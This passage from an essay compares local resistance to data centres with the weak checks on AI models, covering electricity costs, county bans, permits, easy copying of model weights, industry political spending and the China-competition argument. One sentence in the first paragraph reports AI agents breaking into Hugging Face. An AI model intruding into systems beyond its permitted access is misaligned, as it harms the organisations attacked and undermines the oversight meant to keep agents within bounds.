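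*A visible accident or local cost.* Data centres meet this condition without any accident, because neighbours can hear them and worry about their water and electricity bills. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 per cent by the end of the decade. AI models meet it less well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face alarmed governments and AI companies but did not cut off power to any town. A worse incident could change that quickly, as Fukushima did for nuclear power in Germany.

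A data centre needs land, permits and usually a grid connection, and each requirement gives opponents a chance to block the project. More than 500 American counties and municipalities had restricted or banned data centres in 2026, according to ABI Research. Opponents of a new AI model have no comparable chance to block it. In the United States no official has to approve a model's training or release, and in the EU only the Commission can order a company to withdraw it.

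Nobody can hide a data centre that uses as much power as a city, or smuggle it across a border. But the owner of a trained model can copy it to another country in hours, and anyone can download a model whose weights the developer has published.

A town that refuses a data centre has a substitute available, but the AI industry does not. The town loses tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can use the same AI as before, because the computers can be anywhere. Residents therefore give up little by refusing, which helps to explain why refusal is so popular. AI companies have no substitute for compute, so they will spend heavily to find another site.

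Companies that build AI largely agree that they need more data centres, but they disagree about rules for models. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who want stricter rules. Leading makers of a technology rarely fund its opponents, though Anthropic wants regulation rather than a ban.

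*Weak pressure from foreign rivals.* AI fails this condition more clearly than any of the three earlier technologies did. American presidents, generals and company heads say the country must stay ahead of China, and supporters of a national moratorium would have to overcome that argument. The argument matters much less in a county deciding whether to put a data centre next to a school, because local voters bear the noise while any loss of ground to China is spread over the whole country.

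States and counties also compete with other places, which may limit how much their opposition can slow AI. ABI Research expects large training clusters to move to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land, and to places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. Companies that can move easily could train their models elsewhere with little delay.
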